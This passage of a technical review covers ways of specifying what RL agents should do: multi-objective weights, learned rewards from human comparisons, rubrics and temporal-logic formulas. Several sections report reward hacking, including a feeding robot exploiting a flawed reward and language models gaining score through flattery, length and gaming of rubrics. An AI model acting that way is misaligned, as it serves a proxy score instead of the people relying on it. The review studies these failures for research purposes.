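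| Task | Objectives | Hypervolume: best baseline | Hypervolume: D3PO | Expected utility: best baseline | Expected utility: D3PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 2 | 1.20 | 1.35 | 234 | 248 |
| Hopper | 3 | 1.70 | 2.20 | 162 | 176 |
| Ant (four-legged robot) | 2 | 1.17 | 2.88 | 216 | 398 |
| Ant | 3 | 1.08 | 3.65 | 136 | 222 |
| Humanoid | 2 | 2.08 | 4.03 | 367 | 556 |
| Building | 9 | 6.38 | 7.77 | 3,440 | 3,500 |
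| Minecart | 3 | 5.05 | 5.35 | 0.275 | 0.300 |
| Lunar lander | 4 | 1.06 | 1.23 | 18.1 | 25 |

D3PO scored best on both measures on every task. Its lead was large on the ant and humanoid tasks and small on the two-objective hopper and Minecart tasks. On the building task, its lead in expected utility was also small. The baselines included CAPQL, which also trains a single policy, and C-MORL, which trains a separate policy for each point on the Pareto front.

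Ambadkar and colleagues ran all the baselines themselves. They used newer versions of the robot tasks than the original C-MORL and PG-MORL papers did, and gave every method the same network sizes and PPO settings. They also corrected the step counts of these two methods, whose parallel workers had used six to eight times the stated number of steps. This makes the comparison fairer per step, but both methods trained much less than their designers intended. On the humanoid, PG-MORL had a hypervolume of zero, so it had barely learned the task. Nobody has shown that D3PO would keep its lead if every method trained for longer with its own tuned settings.

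A single policy is also smaller than a collection of policies. D3PO represented more than 2,000 trade-offs for the building with 16,887 parameters, while C-MORL's collection used about 3 million. C-MORL's collections never took more than 15 megabytes, so the saving would matter mainly for larger networks. The same approach works for language models, where storing a copy for each preference would take a lot of space. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) reports that one model with the preference in its prompt reached a Pareto front comparable to that of a method with a separate policy for each preference.

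To find out which parts of D3PO matter, Ambadkar and colleagues repeated three tasks with 1.5 million steps. The table gives the hypervolumes:

| Task (two objectives) | Weight, then clip | Normalise, weight, then clip | Full D3PO | D3PO without the diversity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 1.50 | 2.67 | 3.76 | 2.32 |
| Hopper | 1.23 | 1.25 | 1.30 | 1.22 |
| Ant | 1.53 | 1.60 | 1.91 | 1.86 |

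On the humanoid, the policy collapsed to a single behaviour without the diversity penalty, and also with plain early weighting. The strength of the penalty hardly mattered, with hypervolumes between 3.72 and 3.76 for values of λ from 0.01 to 1. On the ant, removing the penalty lowered the hypervolume by only 0.05, less than the variation between seeds.

In the researchers' results for Humanoid-2d, normalising each objective before weighting raised the hypervolume by 1.17, and moving the weights after clipping, so that each objective is clipped separately, added 1.09. These figures do not support their conclusion that separate clipping is the main mechanism and normalisation a secondary one, "particularly in Humanoid-2d". Separate clipping contributed more on the ant, and on the hopper all the differences were small.

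### Whether the weights control the behaviour

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy, Many Styles*, tested the order of weighting and clipping on simulated humanoids. The robots had to walk at a set speed while the user's weights controlled five aspects of style: energy use, arm swing, foot clearance, step width and smoothness. Huang and colleagues weighted the rewards, the advantages before clipping, or the clipped terms. The last option is D3PO's order, although they did not include its diversity penalty. Each policy trained for 1.2 billion steps, with three seeds. These are the hypervolumes:

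| Simulator and task | Weight the rewards | Weight the advantages | Weight the clipped terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoMotions | 0.316 | 0.109 | 0.103 |
| MimicKit, fixed direction | 0.238 | 0.298 | 0.290 |
| MimicKit, changing direction | 0.178 | 0.199 | 0.201 |

Weighting before or after clipping made almost no difference. In a driving simulator with nine objectives, weighting the advantages before clipping gave a higher expected utility than weighting them afterwards (0.634 against 0.586). Weighting even earlier, at the rewards, was the best option by a factor of three in one simulator and the worst in the other. D3PO's order may still help when data is scarce, since Ambadkar and colleagues trained for less than a hundredth as many steps. But these results do not support the idea that such policies work because of separate clipping.

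Huang and colleagues also measured side effects by raising one weight at a time and recording how much the other four aspects of style changed. Weighting the rewards caused the largest side effects on every humanoid task. In ProtoMotions, the side effects were more than twice as large as with the other two options, although the intended change was also about twice as large. A user who asked for higher steps would also get changes to the walk that they hadn't requested.

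Hypervolume and expected utility cannot reveal such problems. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) compared a policy that took weights as an input with two that ignored them, on three games. In a multiplayer battle game, ordinary PPO, which cannot respond to weights, had a hypervolume of 1.33, while the adjustable policy had 0.37. PPO also had the higher expected utility there and in *Snake*. The adjustable policy scored higher on both measures only in *Tetris*.

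Part of the problem is how the field defines expected utility. The version that de las Heras Molins and colleagues examine scores each set of weights by the best outcome the agent produced under any weights. A delivery robot that took the corridor when asked for courtesy and the side passage when asked for speed would therefore get a perfect score. Ambadkar and colleagues avoid this by defining expected utility in terms of what the policy does under the weights it is given. Even under their definition, a policy that performs very well but ignores its weights can still outscore a mediocre one that follows them.

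De las Heras Molins and colleagues propose measuring the rank correlation between each objective's weight and its return. In *Tetris*, the correlations were between 0.70 and 0.87, so raising an objective's weight generally increased its return. In *Snake*, one objective had a correlation of −0.66, so the agent tended to earn less of that reward when the user gave it more weight. Ambadkar and colleagues did not report such correlations for D3PO.

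### What a weighted sum cannot select

Even a perfectly trained policy can produce only outcomes that are best under some set of weights. Suppose an office robot can spend the day delivering parcels, for returns of (10, 0), or watering plants, for (0, 10). It can also alternate between the two jobs, but switching takes time, so the returns are (4, 4). None of these outcomes dominates another. With weight w on parcels and 1 − w on plants, they score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. The larger of the first two scores is always at least 5, so alternating is not the best choice under any weights, even if the office manager prefers it.

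The standard reply is that the robot can randomise. If it tosses a coin every morning and spends the day on one job, its average return is (5, 5), which dominates the alternating policy's (4, 4), so by this argument there is no reason to select the alternating policy. *A Micro-Objective Perspective of Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that deterministic policies are generally not enough for several objectives, but randomised policies are if all objectives share the same discount factor. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the set of average returns randomised policies can achieve is convex, meaning it contains every mixture of any two of its points. Each point on the Pareto front is therefore optimal for some weights.

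The argument depends on the user caring only about averages. A manager who tosses a coin every morning gets no parcels on half the days and dry plants on the other half, and no day resembles (5, 5). The alternating policy remains the best of the three for anyone who needs some of both jobs done every day. *Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) criticizes existing algorithms for ignoring preferences about how returns are distributed, which matter in tasks such as autonomous driving.

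Randomising also leaves a practical problem. When w is exactly 0.5, delivering parcels all day, watering plants all day and every mixture of the two score 5, so the weights do not determine which one the robot chooses. At w = 0.51 it should only deliver parcels, and at w = 0.49 it should only water plants, so a small move of the slider switches the robot from one extreme to the other. Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026) note in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* that the best outcome for given weights may not be unique, and that in practice methods based on weighted sums concentrate on the corners of the achievable set.

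### Logical formulas and other non-linear utilities

One alternative is to combine the objectives by logic. Nottingham, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2021), in *Using Logical Specifications of Objectives in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, scale every reward to lie between 0 and 1 and let the user write a formula over them:

- As with robustness, "and" takes the smaller of two scores and "or" the larger.
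- "Not objective 1" scores 1 minus the reward.
- "Objective 1 ≥ c" scores 1 if the reward is at least c, and 0 otherwise.

A user can ask a cleaning robot to dust half the house and sweep as much as possible, a request that is difficult or impossible to express with weights. If the office robot's rewards are the shares of each job it has finished by evening, the formula "parcels and plants" gives 0 for a day spent on one job and 0.4 for a day spent alternating between the two. Tossing a coin to choose each day's job also scores 0, because the formula applies to each day's rewards before any averaging.

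Nottingham and colleagues trained one agent on a set of 50,000 random formulas. A recurrent network converts the text of each formula into a list of numbers, which the agent takes as an input in place of weights. The agent stores a reward vector for each step, so it can re-score the step under eight formulas and learn from all of them. On a 12-by-12 grid with three objectives (staying on a road, avoiding hazards and moving right), they tested the agent on 100 formulas it had never encountered. The agent did nearly as well as separate agents each trained on one of those formulas. The gap grew with larger grids and more objectives.

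The agent had trouble with a formula that required it to reach either the far right or the far left. Its policy contained loops in the middle of the grid, and it escaped them only because the environment sometimes moved it at random. The language also cannot express the order of events. It cannot express that one objective matters three times as much as another either, which the weights in Karagulle and colleagues' temporal formulas can do.

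Kubo and colleagues keep the weights but change how they combine the objectives. Their utility is

u = −τ log Σₖ exp(ωₖ(Iₖ − Gₖ)/τ),

where Iₖ is an ideal value for objective k that no policy can exceed. When τ is close to zero, this is approximately minus the largest weighted shortfall from the ideal. Take an ideal of (10, 10) for the office robot and weights of 0.7 on parcels and 0.3 on plants. Delivering all day has a shortfall of 10 on plants, weighted to 3. Delivering on 70 per cent of days gives average returns of (7, 3), and the weighted shortfalls are 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 and 0.3 × 7 = 2.1, which is the best result available. A weight of 0.6 would give (6, 4). The slider now moves the robot smoothly along the front, where a weighted sum would have it deliver parcels every day in both cases.

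Kubo and colleagues prove that, in problems with finitely many states and actions, each set of positive weights has exactly one best return vector, which changes continuously with the weights as long as none of them gets too close to zero. They don't prove this for their neural network version, but it had the best average hypervolume rank on eight MO-Gymnasium tasks. Since the utility applies to average returns, it still ranks the coin toss above alternating.

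Ambadkar and colleagues also tried non-linear combinations, including a similar logarithmic formula, but could not make any of them work with PPO. They explain that PPO's clipping limits suit fixed weights, but these formulas in effect change the weights with every batch. Kubo and colleagues avoided the problem by building on soft actor-critic, which does not clip. Hairi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use a related weighted formula and bound the number of samples their algorithm needs.

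Some utility functions define in advance what counts as a good trade-off. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) maximizes the return on the worst-performing objective, and its algorithm computes the weights so the user doesn't have to set them. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2025) uses welfare functions, which favour an even spread across objectives, and learns a set of fair policies for users with different preferences.

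### Negative weights

In his doctoral outline, Ambadkar writes that D3PO is the "first to support non-convex and negative preference weights". Convex weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The later paper by Ambadkar and colleagues does not repeat this claim. It defines the weights as convex, describes D3PO as operating entirely within linear weighting, and reports no experiment with a negative weight. The outline also says that the diversity penalty guarantees the policy cannot collapse and that the whole algorithm provably converges. The paper says only that the penalty discourages collapse, and that there is no convergence result specific to D3PO.

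The published formula would handle negative weights badly. If an action has an advantage of +1 on an objective with a weight of −0.5, the agent should make the action less probable, and PPO should stop the reduction at 20 per cent. But when the advantage is positive, the formula clips only increases in probability. Below the upper limit, the weighted term is −0.5ρ, which keeps pushing the probability down however rare the action has become.

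Designers can avoid this by reversing the sign of the reward before computing the advantages, so that "less of this" becomes an objective with a positive weight. Nottingham and colleagues' "not" does much the same. In one of their examples, a robot is told to dust while increasing the amount of sweeping left to do. That example already covers a simple case of negative preferences, which the doctoral outline calls unexplored for policies of this kind.

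### Choosing the weights

D3PO takes the weights as given and does not learn them from the user. Ambadkar and colleagues built an interface with a slider for each objective next to a live view of the simulated robot, and a user can move the sliders during a run. Nottingham and colleagues warn that finding weights that produce the desired behaviour may take several tries.

Choosing weights by trial and error can mislead even in a simple case. The delivery robot's best route changes only at w = 1/7, so an owner who tries 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 will see it take the corridor every time and may conclude that it cannot do anything else. Other researchers use software that searches for the weights by asking the user questions, which helps only if people can answer them reliably.

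The sliders cover only what the designer thought of, as does the list of events behind a learned formula. If an owner wants a quiet robot and no slider covers noise, the designer has to write a reward for low noise and retrain the policy.

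## Learning a reward function from comparisons

An owner who wants a quiet robot can probably say which of two short clips of the robot she prefers, even if she can't define "quiet" in terms of motor speed, door handling and chimes. Preference-based reinforcement learning uses such choices to learn a reward function, without anyone writing a formula, a list of events or a set of objectives. A program records her choices between pairs of clips and trains a neural network to give higher scores to the behaviour she chose. The agent then trains with the network's score as its reward.

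Researchers were training programs from comparisons before the best-known method appeared in 2017. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes three variants, in which the program learns a policy directly, a model of which option the user prefers, or a numerical score. Most early systems handled only small problems or relied on features that an engineer had chosen. The best-known method, from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), made the third variant work with deep neural networks, and later research mostly builds on it.

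### How the method works

Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to earn more of the predicted reward r̂.
2. The program cuts pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, from the agent's recent runs. The user picks the better clip, calls them equally good or says that she cannot compare them.
3. The program adjusts r̂ to fit all the answers so far.

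Because the agent keeps changing while the user answers, she is always judging something close to its current behaviour.

The third process needs a rule that connects scores to choices. Write R(σ) for the sum of r̂ over all the steps of a clip σ. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives the probability that the user prefers clip 1 as

P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = exp R(σ₁) / (exp R(σ₁) + exp R(σ₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(σ₁) − R(σ₂)))).

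The probability depends only on the difference between the two totals, as in the Elo ratings of chess players. Clips with equal totals each have a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A difference of 1 gives the clip with the higher total a 73 per cent chance, and a difference of 3 gives it a 95 per cent chance.

Training minimizes the sum of −log P over the user's choices. If the network gives clip 1 a 73 per cent chance and she picks it, that answer adds 0.31 to the sum. If she picks clip 2, it adds 1.31, and training changes the scores more. Christiano and colleagues also assume that one answer in ten is random. The predicted probability therefore never exceeds 95 per cent, which limits how much a single careless click can distort the scores.

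"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" trained several reward networks on different samples of the human comparisons, then asked people to compare the pairs of video clips on which the networks disagreed most. On some tasks, this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

### Results in control tasks

On eight simulated robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward after 700 human comparisons per task. Each comparison took a person three to five seconds. Results on seven Atari games were mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. In the racing game *Enduro*, the agent did better than one trained the standard way, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. It never got past the first level of *Qbert*, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

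In the most striking result, a one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips and land upright from 900 human comparisons of clips, which took less than an hour to make. Nobody had a reward function for this behaviour, and one would have been very hard to write. The researchers made the comparisons themselves, and each robot result with human answers comes from a single training run.

Recent work aims to learn more from each comparison. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) starts from a rough reward the designer already has and learns a correction to it. *SP3O* (2026) uses comparisons to adjust the policy directly, without a reward network.

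Many experiments test how well a program recovers a reward function that somebody has already written. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) notes that most robotics research in this field saves money by using a known reward function in place of a person's answers. *SPLC* (2026), on robots that move through crowds, generates its labels automatically from set criteria for good social behaviour. This avoids questioning people, but a designer has to define good social behaviour in advance, which comparisons were supposed to make unnecessary.

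### Different rewards that explain the same answers

Suppose the delivery robot's owner would take away c points for every second of travel and p points for every second near a person. Two clips of two seconds each lose 2c points for time, so the difference between their scores doesn't depend on c, and no number of such comparisons can reveal it. But the route she would want does depend on c, because the side passage is better only if p is more than six times c. If the network happens to learn a reward that is positive at every second, and the run ends on delivery, the robot can earn the most by never making the delivery.

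*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that, in tasks that can end early, adding a constant to the reward can change the best policy without changing any predicted answer to a comparison. Christiano and colleagues gave all runs the same length, so adding a constant changed every run's total reward equally.

Longer or more varied clips also help. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove that unlimited comparisons of clips of every length determine the reward for every step that can occur. These include comparisons that few people could make sensibly, such as whether a single step is better than an empty clip. If the user compares only complete runs, some ambiguity remains, but it does not affect which policy is best in that environment.

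Both results assume that her choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, including how often she picks the lower-scoring option. That frequency shows how far apart the scores are. If she picks the side passage 73 per cent of the time, it is worth one point more than the alternative, but if she picks it every time, her choices show only the order. Suppose she always prefers run X to run Y and run Y to run Z. Scores of 10, 9 and 0 fit these choices as well as scores of 10, 1 and 0. If the robot must choose between a certain Y and an even chance of X or Z, the gamble is worth 5 on average under either set, so the robot should take Y under the first and the gamble under the second.

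Comparing clips also leaves the scores of individual steps ambiguous. A five-step clip with a total of 5 might earn 1 point at each step or all 5 at the first, and the user's answer fits both. This matters because reinforcement learning algorithms usually use the score of each step to decide which actions to encourage. Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *PAWS* by scoring whole clips. Their program gives each recorded clip τ a weight proportional to exp(A(τ)/λ), where A(τ) is the clip's learned score, and trains the policy to imitate the actions in heavily weighted clips. With λ = 1, a clip that scores 2 counts about 7.4 times as much as one that scores 0. They report that PAWS consistently beat earlier methods on simulated robot arms and walking robots. A drawback is that every action in a good clip gets the same credit, including the bad ones.

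### Policies that exploit the learned reward

A network that predicts a user's answers well can still be a bad reward function, as Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They trained a reward function for each of three simulated tasks on 52,326 comparisons, using a known true reward to generate the answers. Then they trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

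| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

On all three tasks, the policy trained on the learned reward scored higher under that reward than the successful policy did (277 against 124 for feeding, for example). The training algorithm had therefore optimized the learned reward effectively, and the problem was the reward itself.

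In the feeding task, almost every recorded run brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front. In those runs, a spoon that was further back was almost always closer to the mouth, and the network learned to reward being further back. A policy that maximizes this reward moves the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. The test comparisons came from the same kind of runs as the training data, so the high accuracy on them did not reveal the error.

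Christiano and colleagues found a similar problem when they collected all their comparisons at the start of training. In *Pong*, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it played endless volleys. Collecting more comparisons during training helps because the user then sees what the policy has begun to exploit.

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, measured how the damage grows with the effort put into maximizing a learned reward. Instead of a trained policy, they used a planner that, at each step, generates 256 variations on the plan of a policy trained to imitate recorded behaviour, scores them with the learned reward and acts on a weighted average. Searching harder means concentrating the weight on the highest-scoring plans instead of spreading it widely.

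When a simulated running robot used a reward learned from crowdworkers' answers, searching harder lowered its true return from 480 to 262. When it used the true reward, searching harder raised the return from 884 to 980. For another task, in which a robot arm had to open a drawer, two researchers compared pairs of clips without knowing their scores. Their choices agreed with the true ranking in about 98 per cent of the pairs they could decide. With a reward learned from 300 of these comparisons, hard search failed to open the drawer in all 20 runs, while the copied policy without any search opened it in all 10.

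Their theory explains why accuracy does not prevent this. Let σ be the spread of the learned reward's errors across the 256 plans, and s a measure of how strongly the planner favours some plans over others. Then

true gain ≥ predicted gain − σs.

If the planner divides its weight equally among the k highest-scoring plans, s = √(256/k − 1). When k is 128, s is 1, so errors can cause a loss of at most σ. When the planner picks only the highest-scoring plan, s is about 16, and the loss can reach about 16σ. The network is also likely to overrate that plan.

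Bakshi and Bose use this bound to derive a rule for how hard to search, estimating σ from 100 ranked pairs of the planner's own proposals. The rule was the safest automatic remedy they tried, but with it the robot earned only 86 to 94 per cent of the copied policy's return on the drawer and a second arm task, so it would have done better with no search. Labelling the planner's own trajectories helped most, which fits the experience with *Pong*.

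Language models trained on comparisons have the same weakness. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) lists long answers, an agreeable tone and flattery among the features that raise a learned score without making a reply better. To limit this exploitation, developers commonly add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, but the penalty also limits how much the model can improve.

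### Checking a score that nobody can read

An engineer can read the formula "G ¬hit" and see what it forbids, but can't read a learned reward this way because it is a large set of network parameters. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) attributes some of the exploitation to this "black-box" form. The spoon error would have been obvious in a formula, because someone would have had to write "further back is better".

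Researchers can partly inspect a learned reward function. Tien and colleagues used saliency maps, which show how the learned reward changes when each input changes slightly. For the target-reaching robot, which had learned to fold its arm and spin, the map showed that the learned reward rose with the speed of one joint and with distance from the target along one axis. The researchers could interpret the map partly because the inputs had names such as "velocity" and they knew the true reward. A map over camera pixels would be much harder to interpret.

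*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) adds a reason to each comparison so the network can distinguish what the user cares about from what happens to accompany it. The delivery robot's owner might say she prefers a clip "because it kept away from the people". In the paper's tests on simulated robot arms, a program supplied the answers.

The owner can also skip the score and watch what the trained robot does. She would notice a spoon behind someone's head, but she would be less likely to notice a fault that appears only when the building is on fire. A formula covers that case even if no one has seen it.

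### What a reward on single steps cannot express

Some preferences cannot be learned this way, even with perfect answers and a readable score. Suppose the delivery robot passes through two corridors and can keep left or right in each. The owner doesn't mind which side it uses, as long as it's the same in both, because switching confuses people walking behind it.

Suppose the reward depends only on the current corridor and the chosen side, with values a_L and a_R in the first corridor and b_L and b_R in the second. The two acceptable runs earn a_L + b_L and a_R + b_R, and the two unacceptable ones earn a_L + b_R and a_R + b_L. Each pair adds up to a_L + a_R + b_L + b_R, so no choice of values makes both acceptable runs earn more than both unacceptable ones. Discounting does not change this, since it multiplies both b values by the same factor.

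*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar two-state example, and another in which an agent on a grid must always move in the same direction. The paper considers three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies and a ranking of trajectories. It proves that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. It also provides an algorithm that finds a suitable reward, or reports that none exists, in time polynomial in the size of the problem. In experiments with random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, some sets were inexpressible under nearly all the conditions tested.

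The standard reply is to add a memory, such as a reward machine, that records which side the robot used in the first corridor. Christiano and colleagues also mention that a recurrent network could base the reward on everything the agent has observed so far. In their Atari experiments, the reward depended on the last four frames.

Memory makes it possible to express the preference, but the program still has to learn it. If the clips last two seconds, the owner never sees both corridors in one clip and so cannot object to the switch. Longer clips would show the switch, but they take longer to judge and give the network many more possible histories to distinguish.

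Preferences about the mix of runs are harder still. An owner might want the robot to split its days between the corridor and the side passage to spread the disturbance. As with weighted sums, this mixture never scores higher than the better route unless the memory carries over from day to day. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives exact conditions under which a reward without memory can express several kinds of preference over policies, including some about risk.

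### Written criteria as rewards

Developers of language models have begun to use rewards that are partly readable. They write a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and a second language model judges whether each answer meets them. In the simplest version, which *RubricArmor* (2026) uses, the reward is the share of criteria that the answer x receives a pass on:

s(x) = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_m)/m,

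where vᵢ is 1 if the judge passes the answer on criterion i and 0 otherwise. Other versions give each criterion its own weight.

A rubric for the delivery robot might include "slows down near people" and "closes doors gently". Unlike a temporal formula, these criteria don't need sensor thresholds, and anyone can read, dispute or edit them. But a language model decides what "gently" means, so part of the preference is still encoded in a neural network, where people can't read it.

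Adding up passes also loses a guarantee that weighted temporal formulas have. Suppose one of a rubric's four criteria is "hits nobody". A run that hits someone but meets the other three criteria scores 0.75, while a run that hits nobody but meets only one other criterion scores 0.5. The designer could give the safety criterion more weight than the rest combined, but would then have to choose numbers again.

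*Autorubric* (2026) reports modest gains from training a language model on prompts that each came with about seven expert-written criteria. On 81 prompts outside the training set, the average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and the number of answers that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30. Answers also became a third shorter, so added length does not explain the higher scores. However, the researchers used the same 81 prompts to choose which version of the model to keep, which tends to inflate the result. Each prompt called for a single reply, so the experiment does not show whether rubrics can guide an agent through a long series of actions.

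Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, address the fact that very different answers can pass the same number of criteria. They borrow a model from educational testing, where some questions separate strong from weak students better than others. In its standard form, the probability that an answer of quality θ meets a criterion is

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))),

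where b is the criterion's difficulty and a is how sharply it separates good answers from bad ones. This is the same curve as in the Bradley–Terry model, with the criterion in place of the second clip. The program estimates θ from the pattern of passes and uses it as the reward. With a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, this scored 1.7 points higher across four sets of tasks than GRPO, a standard training algorithm for language models.

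Rubrics can be exploited too. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes reward hacking as overfitting to a brittle rubric, in which the model meets the listed criteria without serving their purpose. A rubric also contains only what its author could put into words. The owner who can recognize a considerate robot but cannot say what makes it considerate would still have to compare clips.

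## Whether people can supply the preferences these methods need

However well an algorithm learns, the result depends on what the user tells it. She may provide a formula, labels, comparisons, weights or a sentence in plain language, and each requires a different skill:

| The user provides | What she must be able to do | What a designer still provides |
|---|---|---|
| A formula | Write or check temporal logic | The facts it refers to, such as "near" |
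| Labels | Say whether a run is acceptable | The facts and the runs to label |
| Comparisons | Say which of two runs is better | The clips and a model to fit to the answers |
| Weights | Turn a preference into numbers | A separate reward for each objective |
| A sentence | Say what she wants | The facts and a program that translates |

Demonstrations require another skill, and even a good demonstration can misrepresent what the person wants. Karagulle and colleagues cite research in which drivers tended to want an automated car to drive differently from how they drove themselves.

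### Reading and writing formulas

A common argument for temporal logic is that people can read it. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, looked for evidence of this. They found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that called formal specifications interpretable. None reported an experiment in which anyone but its own authors interpreted the specifications.

Siu and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each participant judged 30 cases from a game of capture the flag on a grid. In each case, they saw a starting position and a specification in signal temporal logic, and judged whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win the game. They could answer "yes", "no" because some of those plans would lose, or "no" because no plan could satisfy the specification. They earned 67 cents for each correct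 answer.

Participants got 45 per cent right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Half of the cases in the pool were valid, so someone who answered yes every time would have scored about 50 per cent. Participants leaned towards yes, and were usually right about valid specifications but usually wrong about those that allowed a losing plan. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. The specifications were shown as formulas, English text or decision trees. Participants liked the English best, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy.

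This is a problem for any method that shows the user a finished formula and asks whether it is correct. If the owner of the delivery robot shares this bias, she may well approve the formula that lets the robot chime and then stop before it reaches the door. Roy and Huang instead ask about single runs, which people probably find easier to judge. In *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022), participants judged whether individual traces satisfied formulas in linear temporal logic, and they did better than Siu and colleagues' participants. But they were researchers and students with some training in logic, and they chose between two answers instead of three. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the data and found a similar weakness in these participants, who had more trouble with traces that did not satisfy the formula.

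Over two years, Greenman and colleagues ran three written surveys and one in which participants thought aloud. Participants made many mistakes when they translated English into formulas. They misunderstood "until" and "eventually", and they sometimes left out an "always" or added one by accident. They tended to do well when they translated formulas into English. A user may therefore be better at explaining a formula than at writing it, though Siu and colleagues' results suggest that she could explain it correctly and still miss what it permits.

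Training has not solved the problem so far. *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested whether active learning, here a way of teaching people, helps them check specifications, and the task remained difficult.

Better tools look more promising. *ASQ-IT*, the system in *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), lets people search for clips of an agent by describing its behaviour in a version of linear temporal logic. Participants without training in logic could write these queries and understand the results, although some struggled with constraints and with relations between agents. They could try a query and see which clips it returned, whereas Siu and colleagues' participants had to imagine every plan that a formula allowed.

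Experts benefit from examples too. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes how researchers with backgrounds in logic translated dangerous traffic situations into formulas, but still used a debugger to find gaps between what they had written and what they meant. Siu and colleagues suggest showing users example runs next to each specification. They also suggest asking which of several specifications is valid, since a person who has to choose one cannot say yes to all of them.

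### Translating from plain language

The owner could instead describe what she wants and have a language model write the formula. *RESTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to translate English into signal temporal logic. The model was trained first on pairs of sentences and formulas, then by reinforcement learning with four learned rewards. These favored formulas that used the right facts, kept the meaning of the sentence, were about the right length and resembled a reference formula.

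They report a "formula accuracy" of 68.4 per cent on one set of 2,000 test sentences and 59.9 per cent on another. A version of GPT-4 from early 2024 scored 47.3 and 22.6 per cent on the same sets. That model is now several generations old, so these figures are weak evidence of how well current models translate.

They also do not measure how often a formula means what the user meant. Fang and colleagues compare each formula with its reference symbol by symbol, so a correct formula in a different form loses points. For example, "whenever a person is near, the robot is slow" and "at every moment, no person is near or the robot is slow" mean the same thing, but their formulas use different symbols. The measure may also give partial credit. One of the older systems has a higher accuracy for whole formulas (19.9 per cent) than for their structure alone (18.8 per cent), which would be impossible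 if only complete matches counted. So the 68.4 per cent is probably not the share of formulas that were entirely right.

Because the same formula can be written in different ways, five trained annotators who knew signal temporal logic compared RESTL's output with that of other systems on 100 sentences from the two test sets. On the first set, they preferred RESTL's formula to GPT-4's in 61 per cent of cases and GPT-4's in 13.5 per cent. They judged which formula was better but did not have to decide whether it was safe to use.

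A small mistake can change a formula's meaning. In one of Fang and colleagues' examples, a signal had to stay below 0.3 from one to three time units later. A model without their reinforcement learning wrote F ("eventually") instead of G ("always"). For the delivery robot, the same mistake would turn "stay slow for three seconds" into "be slow at some moment in the next three seconds". The researchers also counted 15 operator errors and 18 numerical errors in 100 formulas from RESTL itself.

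Newer models also make mistakes, though it is not always clear that the model is wrong. One requirement in *ReasonSTL* (2026) begins "If the current surges past 75 amperes". GPT-5.4 wrote a condition that is true only at the moment the current crosses 75. The reference formula applies whenever the current is above 75, so the paper counts GPT-5.4's version as wrong. But "surges past" could reasonably describe the crossing, and only the person who wrote the requirement could say which meaning was intended. *ReasonSTL* acknowledges that strict matching marks some plausible formulas as wrong and that some reference formulas have problems of their own.

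A more accurate translator cannot remove ambiguity. If the owner says "avoid the kitchen and the lobby at lunchtime", she may want the robot to avoid the kitchen all day or only at lunchtime. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) deals with sentences with more than one possible structure, and *ClarifySTL* (2026) has a language model clarify the requirement with the user. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) uses selective conformal prediction, a statistical technique that lets a program withhold answers it is too uncertain about.

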